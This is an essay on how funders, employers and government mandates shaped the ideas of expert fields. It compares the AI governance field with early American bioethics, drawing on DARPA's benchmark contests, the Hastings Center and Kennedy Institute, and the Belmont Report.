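# How funders and institutions shaped the ideas of the AI governance field, compared with bioethics

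## How a funder or an employer can shape what experts study

AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Its practitioners ask, for example, who should test a powerful model before a company releases it, and who is responsible when an automated decision causes harm. The field took shape between about 2005 and 2026, first in a few university institutes, including one at Oxford, and later in think tanks, government bodies and AI companies. A handful of donors paid for much of it. AI safety researchers in the field try to prevent severe harm, historically from very capable future systems. AI ethics researchers have concentrated on bias, privacy, labour and corporate power. Would the same scholars have asked different questions if someone else had employed and paid them?

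The same question applies to bioethics, the field of expertise on moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, which has a longer record to examine. It formed in the United States from the late 1960s, as new machines and new kinds of experiment forced doctors to make choices their training did not cover, such as when to switch off a ventilator or how much to tell a patient who joins a trial. Private centres came first, funded by foundations, and government commissions and research budgets followed. In both fields, the grants, mandates, hires and publications are documented, but a patron's effect on the ideas must nearly always be inferred from those documents. A few concepts from political science and sociology help to avoid unsupported inferences.

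### Experts and the questions they leave alone

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, used the term "epistemic community" for a group of specialists to whom governments turn when a problem is technical and its consequences are uncertain. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for weighing evidence, and a common policy project. In the international debate over whaling, cetologists (biologists who study whales), industry managers and environmental campaigners all had a policy they wanted. Haas argued that the cetologists, as an epistemic community, would withdraw from the debate if they met evidence against their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

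That test is demanding, and the definition does not mention who pays. Haas did recognise that a shared faith in scientific method does not protect scientists in a bureaucracy from the pressures of the institutions where they work. Another question is how much agreement a community needs. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms control community was several factions with some common ground and shared rivals. AI governance, with its safety and ethics wings, looks more like the arms control community than like the cetologists.

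Experts compete with each other as well as advising governments. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as rivals for jurisdiction, or recognised authority over a kind of problem. One of his cases is "personal problems" in America after 1850. The clergy had long handled people's private misery. Doctors began to treat it as nervousness, and psychiatrists and psychotherapists extended the claim. Abbott titled the last part of this account "The Clergy Surrender". People went on being unhappy in much the same ways, but a psychiatrist asks about an illness where a minister might have asked about a soul. A new technology sets off similar contests because no profession yet has recognised authority over its problems. An employer who hires philosophers, lawyers or engineers to work on those problems is supporting that profession's claim to them.

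Some questions have no profession to study them and no one to fund the work. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that social movements or civil society groups want but that remains unfunded, unfinished or ignored. People living beside American oil refineries and chemical plants suspected that the fumes made them ill, but there was little research to show whether they were right. From 1994 they had a cheap device, known as the bucket, that takes in air over a few minutes and so can catch a flare or an accident. Regulators who wanted a broad picture sampled for twenty-four hours every sixth day, and Louisiana set its limits as averages over eight hours or a year. In 2001 activists announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy held 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State experts rejected such comparisons, with some reason,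 since a few minutes' reading is not an annual average. But the neighbours wanted to know whether short peaks do harm, and a standard written in averages gave nobody a reason to study that.

### Four channels

A funder or employer can shape a field by influencing which questions get money, who gets hired, what form an argument must take to be usable, and which credentials people need to speak as experts.

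Money is the most obvious of these influences, and its effects accumulate. Frickel and colleagues describe an early 1990s campaign to phase out most industrial uses of chlorine. Chemical companies had spent decades developing chlorine compounds. Research on substitutes was technically feasible, but it had no large body of specialists and no budget, so sceptics could always point out how few results it had produced.

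Hiring shapes what experts study through the interests and loyalties they already have. In the 1960s, the main American funder of AI was the defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA). *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, quotes the motto of the official who ran the agency's early computing programmes: "Fund people, not projects!" Edward Feigenbaum, who built a leading AI group at Stanford, remembered the agency as having an "in" group, which people joined by being a student of one of a few founders.

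The refinery case shows that the form of an argument affects how it is received. The bucket samples got a hearing because they were analyzed with the same laboratory method as the official ones, but they fell outside the averaging rule, which gave officials a reason to set them aside. Form matters in ethics and policy too. A commission that must publish recommendations needs principles that officials can apply, and a safety team needs a test it can run before a launch date. Scholars whose arguments fit neither need may go unread even if they are right.

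People without scientific credentials often accept being excluded from decisions about what experts study. Sahra Gibbon, an anthropologist among Frickel's co-authors, studied a British breast cancer charity whose supporters raised large sums for genetic research. Few of them wanted to influence what the scientists studied, and one said that laypeople could not contribute significantly to that choice. Research on possible environmental causes of the disease remained marginal without anyone having to forbid it.

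### Selection and influence

Suppose 100 researchers might enter a new field. Fifty think question A matters most, and fifty think question B does. A donor who cares about A funds forty from the first group and ten from the second. Nobody changes their mind or distorts a result, yet 80% of the funded work is on A. This is a selection effect, in which the donor changes the field's output by choosing people who already held certain views.

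In a second case, the donor hires twenty-five people from each group without regard to opinion. Over the next few years, fifteen of the B people switch to A, because A is what their director praises and what gets contracts renewed. The funded work again splits forty to ten, but this time the cause is an influence effect, a change in what the supported people think, study or publish. Someone who reads only the funded publications finds 80% favoring A in both cases, although the whole population is still evenly split in the first case and favors A by 65 to 35 in the second.

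Selection is milder than persuasion for each researcher, but it may be no milder for the field. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) simulates twenty scientists choosing between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. The scientists use somewhat different methods, and a company pays for extra experiments by those whose methods favor the worse treatment. Newcomers learn their methods from established researchers in proportion to how much those researchers produce. Suppose newcomers also learn this way from the 100 researchers above, and each funded researcher writes three papers a year while each unfunded one writes one. The forty funded and ten unfunded supporters of A then write 130 papers, and the supporters of B write 70. As a result, 65% of the next generation trains under somebody who works on A, even though nobody has been persuaded of anything.

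In the simulations, even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. A public agency that rewarded the most productive scientists made this worse, because the company's money had already raised the output of the scientists it favoured. Ignoring company-funded experiments when judging applicants helped. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance whose methods will suit it. They rebuilt the model with a funder that has to learn this from results, and the funder still shifted the consensus. Awarding some grants at random counteracted the shift. Simulations of this kind show that selection can bias a field even when funders don't influence individual researchers, but not how often this happens.

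Holman and Bruner also discuss a real case, involving drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s the cardiologist Joel Morganroth judged these drugs by whether they steadied the heartbeat, which takes days or weeks to measure. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived, which takes years. Drug companies paid for Morganroth's kind of research, and it became the usual method. A trial reported in 1989 then showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By then they had killed at least tens of thousands of people. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he took company money, and he kept his funding. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast with company funding, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. This is what selection predicts, but the money may also have influenced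 opinions, since funding can hold a person to a view he might otherwise have dropped.

The most useful evidence comes from comparing the same people's work before and after a change of funder or employer. If a researcher's topics stay the same after a move from a university to a company, the company's choice of whom to hire is the more likely explanation for what it publishes. If the topics change soon after the move, the company may have influenced them, but people also move because their interests have already begun to change, so their work in the years before matters too. A change in an organisation's mandate provides a second test. If the subjects change while the staff stay, the mandate is probably the cause, whereas if they change because staff left, the organisation has selected new people. A list of grants is weaker evidence than either because it omits the applicants a donor turned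 down, and the donor's effect on a field depends just as much on what happened to them.

### A funder changes the test of merit

AI research itself went through a change of this sort. For its first decades the field relied on very few patrons. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, gives several reasons: the work was concentrated in a handful of well-connected laboratories, needed expensive computers, and produced little that anyone could sell. At first the patrons exercised little control. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA gave the leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military use. Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA staff then wrote the military justifications themselves and attached them to the proposals, and that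 the Stanford copies never contained them. This is one man's recollection, from one favoured laboratory, but it suggests that a mandate may not describe what people did.

Companies had sold "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by specialists, for tasks well beyond them. When the products disappointed, the funding ended in the late 1980s. In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a way to measure what the agency was getting for its money. Research teams would compete on recordings that their programs had not met before. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

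Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon faced a statistical model from BBN Technologies, of a type that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, to general surprise, and won easily the following year against a larger field. Contests with a shared dataset and a single score, known as benchmarks, spread from speech to language and vision, and eventually to conferences that DARPA had no part in. Researchers almost had to have a leading score to publish at the main machine learning venues. They had once been expected to plot how much data a method needed to reach a given accuracy, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots.

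All four channels are visible here. DARPA picked the problems and divided them into tasks, brought in company laboratories alongside the universities, and decided what form a claim of progress had to take to count. The score became a credential that a newcomer could earn without a famous supervisor. Koch and Peterson argue that the long-run drawback was a "monoculture". In their analysis of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, work on deep learning, which trains large many-layered neural networks, grew rapidly after 2013 while work on other methods did not. They also argue that researchers came to put accuracy ahead of questions about efficiency and explanation.

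It is harder to say how much of this DARPA caused. Its contests settled a dispute that years of argument had not, so researchers also learned something from them. Deep learning needed graphics processors and very large datasets, which DARPA's scoring rule did not supply, and it might have won under many other rules. The counts of papers track methods rather than people, so they can't show whether researchers changed their methods or were replaced by others who already used the new ones. Some of the older school left for industry, and statisticians and engineers came in. The evidence supports the narrower claim that DARPA, wanting to see a return on a small budget, introduced a measure that researchers kept using to judge one another long after that budget had ceased to matter.

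By 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were together spending at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited between 2018 and 2022, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. It also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. Companies would produce such a gap if they simply hired the ablest researchers, but also if they drew able researchers towards the subjects other companies were already citing.

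## Foundations and the first bioethics centres, 1969 to 1978

Until the 1960s American doctors had authority over medical ethics, and few of them thought the subject needed much study. Albert Jonsen, one of the first bioethicists and later a historian of the field, gave the example of Ernest Ceriani, a Colorado country doctor whom *Life* magazine photographed in 1948. Ceriani came when patients called, kept their secrets and often took no payment but thanks. Jonsen wrote that for such doctors, ethics was a matter of conduct and character. The disputes they heard about at medical society meetings concerned quacks and prepaid group practices. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reprinted the passage in its research on how young fields grow. Even in a 1966 series of editorials on the profession's code, Jonsen found no hint that anything in it puzzled doctors. Less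 than twenty years later, medical students were learning their ethics from books by philosophers and theologians.

### How doctors lost the subject

In *Before Bioethics* (2013), Robert Baker attributed the rise of bioethics to the reluctance of the American Medical Association (AMA), the profession's main organisation, to pronounce on ethics. From 1903 the AMA presented its principles as standards by which physicians could judge their own conduct, and until the 1970s it left each doctor to interpret them according to conscience. Judges, legislators and officials therefore turned for guidance to an "oddball collection" of intellectuals, much as, in Baker's comparison, the cola companies took over the trade in alcohol during Prohibition. Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought this perhaps the most compelling explanation of the field's rise in *Some Case Studies in Early Field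 Growth* (2017).

Baker's best evidence comes from Europe, where doctors had the same ventilators and dialysis machines as in America. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the terms of euthanasia with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no part in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service restricted dialysis to younger patients without public debate. Medical bodies in both countries still spoke for medical ethics, so governments dealt with them. The comparison is useful because it holds the technology roughly constant, but it rests on a few episodes, and other things differed too. For example, a single national health service can ration treatment in private more easily than thousands of American hospitals can.

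Medical school curricula are firmer evidence that American doctors had neglected medical ethics. None of the 94 schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in it, and fifteen offered no course. By 1984, 84% required one. Publishers had seen no market for textbooks by doctors, so teachers used what the bioethicists had written.

This vacuum explains how outsiders got in, but the new authorities could have come from any of several groups. In 1957 anaesthetists had asked Pope Pius XII when they might stop trying to resuscitate a patient. At a medical congress in 1966, a speaker wanted doctors to work with the clergy, and perhaps with lawyers, social workers or nurses. To work on the subject full time, however, outsiders needed salaries, a place to meet and somewhere to publish, and from 1969 a few donors began to pay for these.

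### Two centres

In 1969 Daniel Callahan and his neighbour Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded an organisation, later named The Hastings Center, on the second floor of Callahan's house in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. Callahan had taken a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard hoping to study what makes a good life, but a professor told him, "We don't do that kind of thing now." He became a magazine editor in New York. In a 2019 essay for The Hastings Center, he recalled that while writing a book on abortion in a medical library there, he began browsing the journals and noticed articles on new ethical problems.

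Callahan's mother lent the first money. The historian Tina Stevens writes in *The History of Bioethics* (2014) that by the end of the first year the founders had won grants from John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. They turned down any tie to a university and, to avoid corporate influence, at first sought no money from companies. The budget doubled every year until 1974 and reached $1 million by 1977.

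*Institute of Society, Ethics and the Life Sciences* (Peck, 1974), whose title was the Center's formal name, is an account by Susan Peck, who worked on the Center's publications, of how it ran at the end of 1973. The Center had 77 fellows, all with full-time jobs elsewhere. They met in research groups of fifteen to twenty people from different professions to debate commissioned papers at length. The Center published the *Hastings Center Report* every two months and had about five thousand paying members. The National Endowment for the Humanities was about to fund four one-year fellowships for people who wanted to retrain in the subject.

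The second centre opened in July 1971 at Georgetown University in Washington, with $1.35 million from the Joseph P. Kennedy Jr. Foundation. Its first director, the obstetrician André Hellegers, wanted his centre inside a university, unlike Callahan. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bioethics Centers*, the Hastings founders feared that a university would pull their fellows back into separate disciplines, while the Kennedy Institute set up faculty chairs and a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophy department. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

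Georgetown's scholars also built the field's reference works. Hellegers and the theologian LeRoy Walters started a research library, which they formally established in 1973. Their colleagues compiled a bibliography of bioethics and edited the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, which appeared in 1978. Georgetown offered newcomers a degree, a reading list and the prospect of a post, while established scholars had a meeting place and a journal at Hastings.

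### Whether the donors chose the topics

The closest match between a donor and a topic is at Hastings. Callahan and Gaylin began with four research groups, on behaviour control, death and dying, genetics, and population, and Rockefeller had long supported population research. According to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Population Council*, he founded the Population Council in 1952 because the Rockefeller Foundation, where he was a trustee, approached population only through food production, and he wanted work on fertility and contraception. The family's interest was older. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Population Related Fields* quotes a 1924 letter in which an adviser, Raymond Fosdick, told Rockefeller's father that population was one of the great perils of the future.

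In 1971 the Hastings population group finished one of the Center's first large reports, "Ethics, Population and the American Tradition", for the federal Commission on Population Growth and the American Future. Rockefeller, who had helped to pay for the Center, chaired the commission.

Callahan was interested in population before Rockefeller's grant to the Center, so the grant looks more like a selection effect than influence. He had edited the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* during the 1960s, when Catholics were arguing fiercely about contraception. Before founding the Center, he had also spent a year at the Population Council studying the ethics of family planning programmes, and the Ford Foundation had then paid for his book on abortion. But Rockefeller had founded the Population Council seventeen years before the Center opened, so earlier patronage had helped to produce the kind of scholar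 that the later grant supported.

Rockefeller's work on population does not explain the other three groups, and Callahan remembered the Center's first major project as one on brain death. Even the population group studied subjects that were awkward for the Population Council, such as the ethics of testing contraceptives and the politics of population aid to other countries. Rockefeller may not have minded. Eve Buckley's research, described in the Rockefeller Archive Center's *New Research*, documents debates on the ethics of population control among the staff of his own organisations.

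Callahan said in 2019 that most of the Center's early topics had lasted, with population growth the exception. He attributed that topic's decline mainly to falling birth rates in developed countries. But the Center also lost its most interested patron on the subject when Rockefeller died in 1978. Only a year-by-year comparison of grants and projects could show which mattered more.

The evidence at Georgetown is more mixed. The Kennedy Foundation's main cause was intellectual disability, which had affected the family through Rosemary Kennedy, a sister of the president. One early bioethics case fits that cause. Stevens describes how, in 1969, the parents of a baby with Down syndrome at Johns Hopkins Hospital refused permission for an operation to clear a blocked intestine, and the baby starved to death over fifteen days. Some staff were so disturbed that they took the matter outside the hospital.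 The Kennedy Foundation had a film made about the case and showed it in 1971 at a symposium in Washington. The film caused such indignation that the hospital's directors announced a review board, with members from several professions, to advise on difficult cases.

The foundation had drawn public attention to a question in which it had a strong interest, but the staff had raised the question first. By 1973 the Supreme Court's abortion ruling and a new law against disability discrimination were also changing the argument about who should decide for a newborn. Georgetown's other early work shows little sign of the family's cause. The library and encyclopedia covered the whole field, and the foundation also paid for general teaching in medical ethics at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and at the University of Wisconsin's medical school in 1973. The Kennedys were Catholic and Georgetown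 is a Jesuit university, but the institute's scholars became best known for *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which rests on principles meant for readers of any faith or none.

According to the historian David Rothman, whom Stevens quotes, the Hopkins case also helped philosophy become the leading academic discipline in the field, because people saw the problem as one of individual ethics, about who should decide for the child. Neonatal wards also raised the questions of whether they were the best use of the money and why most of the babies there came from poor families. Sociologists and economists were better equipped to study these questions, and the review boards had no reason to take them up.

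### Answers that officials could use

Money affected how Hastings worked more visibly than it affected which topics it studied. In 1971 a contact at the federal health department warned the Center that administrators would take little interest unless it helped to resolve problems as well as analyze them. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, refused to renew a grant for work on the ethics and law of genetic technologies. The NIH complained of an "antitechnological" bias, too much weight on individual rights relative to the greatest good of the greatest number, and the Center's failure to give screening agencies guidelines.

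According to Stevens, the Center settled into taking grants to write guidelines for technologies that everyone presumed would go ahead. It published guidelines on mass genetic screening, for example, but would not join a lawsuit that black groups had brought against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. Its leaders also chose to advise doctors and scientists rather than address the public, and critics told them to get out of the ivory tower.

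Stevens thinks the limits on funding helped keep the Center out of court, though she gives other reasons too. The founders feared that an adversarial role would split the fellows into factions, and they wanted a reputation for having no ideology. The NIH's demands and the Center's practice are both on record, but equally cautious founders with less restricted funding might also have stayed out of court.

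The demand for usable answers also affected who counted as an expert. Theologians had been the first scholars to take up the new medical questions. Callahan remembered a conference at Haverford College in the summer of 1974 as the moment when secular philosophers arrived in large numbers. They thought the theologians vague and covertly sectarian, and for years Callahan had trouble persuading them to tolerate theologians at project meetings. A federal commission that began work the same year needed arguments that would carry weight with the whole public, and philosophers and lawyers provided them.

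Social scientists fared little better. Callahan admitted that bioethicists had not rushed to consult them, and attributed this to the analytical style of moral philosophy. Funding may also have played a part. The National Endowment for the Humanities, one of the first donors to Hastings, exists mainly to support subjects such as philosophy and history, so it was more likely to fund a philosopher than a sociologist. But the philosophers' habits predated the grants, so Callahan's explanation does not depend on funding.

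### One word with two meanings

The new field might have covered much more than medicine. Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher at the University of Wisconsin, used the word "bioethics" in 1970 and in the title of a book the following year. He worried about overpopulation and the destruction of species, and he prefaced the book with a creed on what individuals should do about them. Lisa M. Lee explains that Potter wanted to connect biology with the humanities because he feared for human survival, and that he asked scientists to consider the earth's whole ecosystem as they tried to improve human life.

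At about the same time, Hellegers and Sargent Shriver, who had married into the Kennedy family, chose the word "bioethics" for the institute they were planning at Georgetown. The historian Warren Reich (1995), in *The Word "Bioethics"*, confirmed that the two conceptions clashed from the start. Potter's remained marginal. Georgetown's became the accepted one, and it dealt mostly with the dilemmas of patients and doctors, such as transplants, dialysis, genetic screening and artificial respiration. Yet Reich also found that Hellegers himself took a more global view. If so, the founder's intentions cannot fully explain why the field became so narrow.

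In 1975, the institute at Georgetown could offer a student a degree, the prospect of a chair, and colleagues who wrote the reference works, while Potter could offer a laboratory, a book and an argument. Its librarians and editors decided, entry by entry, what counted as bioethics, and later scholars searched under the headings they chose. The Kennedy Foundation did fund ethics at Potter's own university in 1973, but the money went to the medical school's programme in medical ethics.

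Georgetown also benefited because its bioethics was about patients and could help hospitals settle urgent cases, while the environmental movement was already taking up Potter's concerns. A study that Muehlhauser cites found that about half of the thirty leading American environmental organisations were founded between 1967 and 1973, and the federal government opened the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Someone worried about vanishing species in 1971 had many organisations to join and little reason to call themselves a bioethicist.

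The questions most likely to be neglected were those that fell between the two fields, such as what doctors owe to patients whose neighbourhood is making them ill. Stevens says the narrower meaning distanced bioethics from an environmental movement that was challenging powerful institutions. Reich believes Hastings at first favoured a broader scope that included environmental health, though Stevens thinks this depends on what one means by "at first". By the end of 1973, the only Hastings research group whose work was close to Potter's subject was the one on population.

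### What the money bought

Muehlhauser estimated that the early funders spent between $10 million and $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The first grant to Georgetown would have been between a fifteenth and a seventh of that. He concluded that, with this money, the funders probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. From his reading, he thought the field would have grown far more slowly without them, but he was much less sure of this. He also could not establish whether the funders had steered their grantees or only paid them.

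Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in their 2008 history of the field, thought it highly likely that bioethics would have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. The National Endowment for the Humanities provided funding from the first year, and the NIH and the National Science Foundation were supporting Hastings by 1973, so bioethics would still have had some money without the Rockefellers and Kennedys. But it might have had fewer full-time bioethicists, and they might have depended more on the agencies whose research they were judging.

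Founders of the field tend to give the donors a smaller part. Callahan (2012), in *The Hastings Center and the early years of bioethics*, named three causes of the Center's founding: public scrutiny of medicine, moral worry about new technology, and his own wish to put philosophy to practical use. On this more familiar view, scandals and new technology created the demand, and the donors responded to it. The physician Henry Beecher had described 22 unethical experiments in 1966, and researchers at Willowbrook, a New York institution, had infected children with hepatitis. Callahan reported in 1971 that the Center was receiving about ten inquiries a day, prompted mainly by news stories.

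The demand was real, but the familiar story does not fit the dates perfectly. The most notorious case, the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated, did not become widely known until 1972, after both centres had opened. Stevens also points out that some of the earliest alarm came from scientists. At a conference in Ohio in 1963, the geneticist Guido Pontecorvo said that biologists had learned from nuclear energy that they had a duty to inform society about their work. Scandals and new machines can explain why Americans wanted moral advice in those years. But Europe had them too, as Baker observed, and they do not explain why the advice came from research institutes full of philosophers.

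Stevens mainly disputes the idea that bioethics restrained medicine. In the 1950s and 1960s, widely read critics such as Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse had asked who controlled science and for what purposes. She argues that bioethicists turned this political challenge into ethical questions that committees could manage with guidelines, and so helped "midwife" disturbing technologies into ordinary use. She does not claim they intended this. She wants historians to ask why medical institutions took up this kind of bioethics when other kinds of criticism were available, which is in effect a question about selection.

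Brain death, the first major project at Hastings, is one of her main examples. In *Bioethics in America* (2000), she argued that doctors redefined death mainly because transplant surgeons needed living organs. In his 2004 review of the book, the Catholic ethicist Kevin O'Rourke found this persuasive but objected that doctors often use the brain-death criteria when nobody is planning a transplant.

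Two other facts count against the midwife thesis. First, the NIH turned Hastings down in 1975 partly because it considered the Center hostile to technology. Stevens can reply that such refusals taught the Center to be more helpful, and the guidelines it wrote for paying clients support her. Second, according to Baker, British and Dutch doctors brought in the same machines with hardly any bioethicists to help them, so the technology did not need bioethics to spread. Bioethicists may still have helped it spread in the United States, where the AMA had stopped speaking with authority. Jonsen, a bioethicist who reviewed Stevens's book critically, thought the field had done something closer to the reverse. He considered the national commissions its showpieces because they had radically changed the way American scientists conduct research.

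## Government commissions and the rise of principles, 1974 to 2001

In July 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, Congress created a commission to propose protections for people who take part in medical and behavioural research. Known as the National Commission, it was the first of the commissions that Jonsen admired. It had eleven members and lasted until 1978. Several of its reports dealt with research on people who could not easily refuse to take part, such as children and prisoners. It also produced the Belmont Report, a short statement of three ethical principles. A longer version of that list became the usual way to discuss medical ethics in America. John Evans, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the list prevailed because it suited government officials, and that it displaced an older argument about what medicine should be for.

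### What Congress asked for

In the *National Research Act* (1974), Congress told the commission to identify "the basic ethical principles" that should underlie research on human subjects and to write guidelines that followed from them. It also listed matters the commission had to consider, including informed consent, the weighing of risks against benefits, the selection of subjects, and the boundary between research and ordinary medical care.

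The Secretary of the health department chose the members and had to consider suggestions from the National Academy of Sciences. Exactly five members had to have done research on human subjects. *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and one member from public affairs, Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. Scientists thus held just under half the seats on a body that would propose rules for them.

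The commission could only advise, but Congress required the Secretary to publish each recommendation within 60 days and then, within 180 days, to adopt it or give reasons for refusing. The commission issued its first report, on research with fetuses, in May 1975, and by July the department had turned the recommendations into regulations. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the department began to disregard its duty to respond after the commission disbanded. The department never finalized rules for research on people in mental institutions.

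Congress also ordered a much wider study of the ethical, social and legal implications of advances in medicine, including what the public thought of them. The Secretary had to respond to the commission's recommendations on how scientists should treat their subjects, but could set aside its conclusions from the wider study.

### Three words and a textbook

The commissioners chose their principles in February 1976, at a four-day retreat in the Smithsonian's Belmont conference centre. They considered as many as seven and kept respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at Georgetown's Kennedy Institute, joined the staff afterwards to write the report. In *Tom Beauchamp* (2004), an oral history for the Department of Health and Human Services, he recalled asking the staff director what the three principles meant. The director replied that he wasn't sure,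 that the commission might not be either, and that it was Beauchamp's job to find out.

Kenneth Ryan, the chairman, refused to reopen the choice of words because that would start a new discussion. The commissioners found Beauchamp's draft too philosophical. They wanted something readable for members of institutional review boards, the local committees that approve research on human subjects, so Beauchamp took out Kant and Mill. He estimated that the commissioners' recorded discussion of the report would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. Everyone thought the other reports mattered more, and he assumed he had been given "the dregs" because he was new.

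*The Belmont Report*, by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, derives a practice from each of its three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent and protection for people who cannot decide for themselves. Beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits. Justice requires fair selection, so that researchers do not pick welfare patients or prisoners just because they are easy to reach. Congress had listed all three practices two years before the retreat, so to that extent the principles gave reasons for attending to topics the mandate had already set. The commissioners described the principles as "generally accepted in our cultural tradition" and added that others might be relevant.

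Beauchamp was also writing a textbook with James Childress, who held the Kennedy Institute's chair in Christian ethics. In a course they taught there, Beauchamp played the utilitarian, who judges rules by their consequences, and Childress the deontologist, who thinks some duties hold whatever the consequences. According to *In Memoriam*, a tribute by Childress and Kahn published after Beauchamp's death in 2025, the two noticed that their theories often supported the same few principles. Their textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), has four: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice.

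The Belmont Report put two rules under beneficence, "do not harm" and a rule to maximize benefits while minimizing harms. Beauchamp and Childress made the avoidance of harm a separate fourth principle. They also narrowed respect for persons to respect for autonomy. Beauchamp had complained that the commission's principle of respect for persons was a "mishmash" of respect for people's choices and the duty to protect them, but the commissioners overruled him.

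None of the four principles outranks the others. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, beneficence favours giving it and autonomy favours accepting her refusal. The doctor or committee has to weigh the two principles in that particular case. Critics named the method principlism.

Beauchamp worked on the Belmont Report and the textbook Principles of Biomedical Ethics in the same years, for different readers. The commission shortened his draft of the report, removed its references to philosophers and kept a principle that he thought confused. In the textbook, he could separate the ideas as he wished. The commission doesn't seem to have changed his mind about anything, but it changed the form of his argument, and this effect is unusually well documented.

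### From ends to means

Evans (2022), in *A Critical History of Bioethics*, begins with the 1960s, when scientists held meetings about birth control, organ transplants and genetic engineering. They debated what goals these technologies should serve, such as perfecting humanity, ending inequality or obeying God. Theologians thought such questions were theirs to answer and challenged the scientists' right to do so. The dispute drew in the public and then Congress, which held hearings from 1968. Scientists feared that politicians would decide directly which experiments to allow. After the Tuskegee syphilis study became public, Congress had to act. It could have banned whole lines of research, but it set up a commission instead.

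Evans argues that this changed the audience. The scientists and theologians had tried to persuade one another and the public. The commissioners wrote for a department that had to turn their advice into regulations, and its unelected officials could not appear to impose their own morality. Evans asks readers to imagine the outcry if the NIH director announced a policy based on personal moral beliefs. It is much safer for officials to say they have applied values that all citizens share.

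A short list of principles also makes a messy argument look like a calculation that outsiders can check, which Evans thinks is part of the appeal of cost-benefit analysis too. Jonsen, who sat on the commission, later wrote that the principles gave policymakers "a clear and simple statement of the ethical basis for regulation". The principles fitted American law, which broadly leaves people to pursue their own good until they harm someone else. Doctors could accept them because they already believed in helping patients and avoiding harm. In Evans's account, doctors disagreed with the reformers mainly about who would apply the principles.

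Evans objected that the ends of medicine were no longer open to debate. Once everyone has to accept the four principles as the ends, the only remaining question about a new technology is whether it serves them. For example, people who think humans should not have the power to change genes that their descendants will inherit must show that the change would harm an individual or violate someone's autonomy if they want to be heard. According to Evans, the best argument bioethicists found against such changes, apart from safety, was that people who do not yet exist have not consented. He considers this a poor way to talk about what one generation owes another.

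His other example concerns trials of cochlear implants, devices that give some deaf people a sense of sound. A scholar of disability might object that the trials lead society to devalue bodies that differ from the norm. A review board can do little with that objection because its task is to protect the people in the trial. Under federal regulations, boards should not consider the possible effects of research on public policy.

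Evans finds principlism utterly dominant in research review and in hospitals, and very strong in advice to government. Philosophers and others who write for the public or for one another still argue about ends, though he thinks they have little effect on policy.

### The genetic engineering study

Evans had first worked out the argument in *Playing God?* (2002), a history of the American debate over human genetic engineering. He used citation patterns in the literature from the late 1950s to 1995 to trace which professions shaped the debate in each of four periods. He also studied documents and interviews from two commissions that had written about genetic engineering, one run by the government and the other by the United Methodist Church. The church commission let him study experts who did not answer to government officials.

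Following Max Weber, he distinguished two kinds of argument. In a "thick" debate, people ask whether an action is consistent with ultimate ends, and they argue about the ends and the means together. In a "thin" debate, they take the ends as given and ask which means would best achieve them. People in a thick debate might ask whether parents should choose their children's traits at all, while people in a thin one might ask whether a particular technique is safe enough and whether the parents have consented.

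The early scientific enthusiasts hoped to improve the human species. When theologians objected, the scientists reduced their stated aim to relieving suffering, which was much harder to oppose. They also lobbied for advisory commissions instead of regulation. Evans argues that the debate thinned most decisively in the President's Commission, which succeeded the National Commission and worked from 1980 to 1983. Its report on genetic engineering led the NIH to set up a group on the technical and ethical sides of gene therapy. By then bioethicists were becoming the recognised experts. Evans considered the spread of democracy and a long historical trend towards calculation as explanations for the thinning, but preferred competition between professions.

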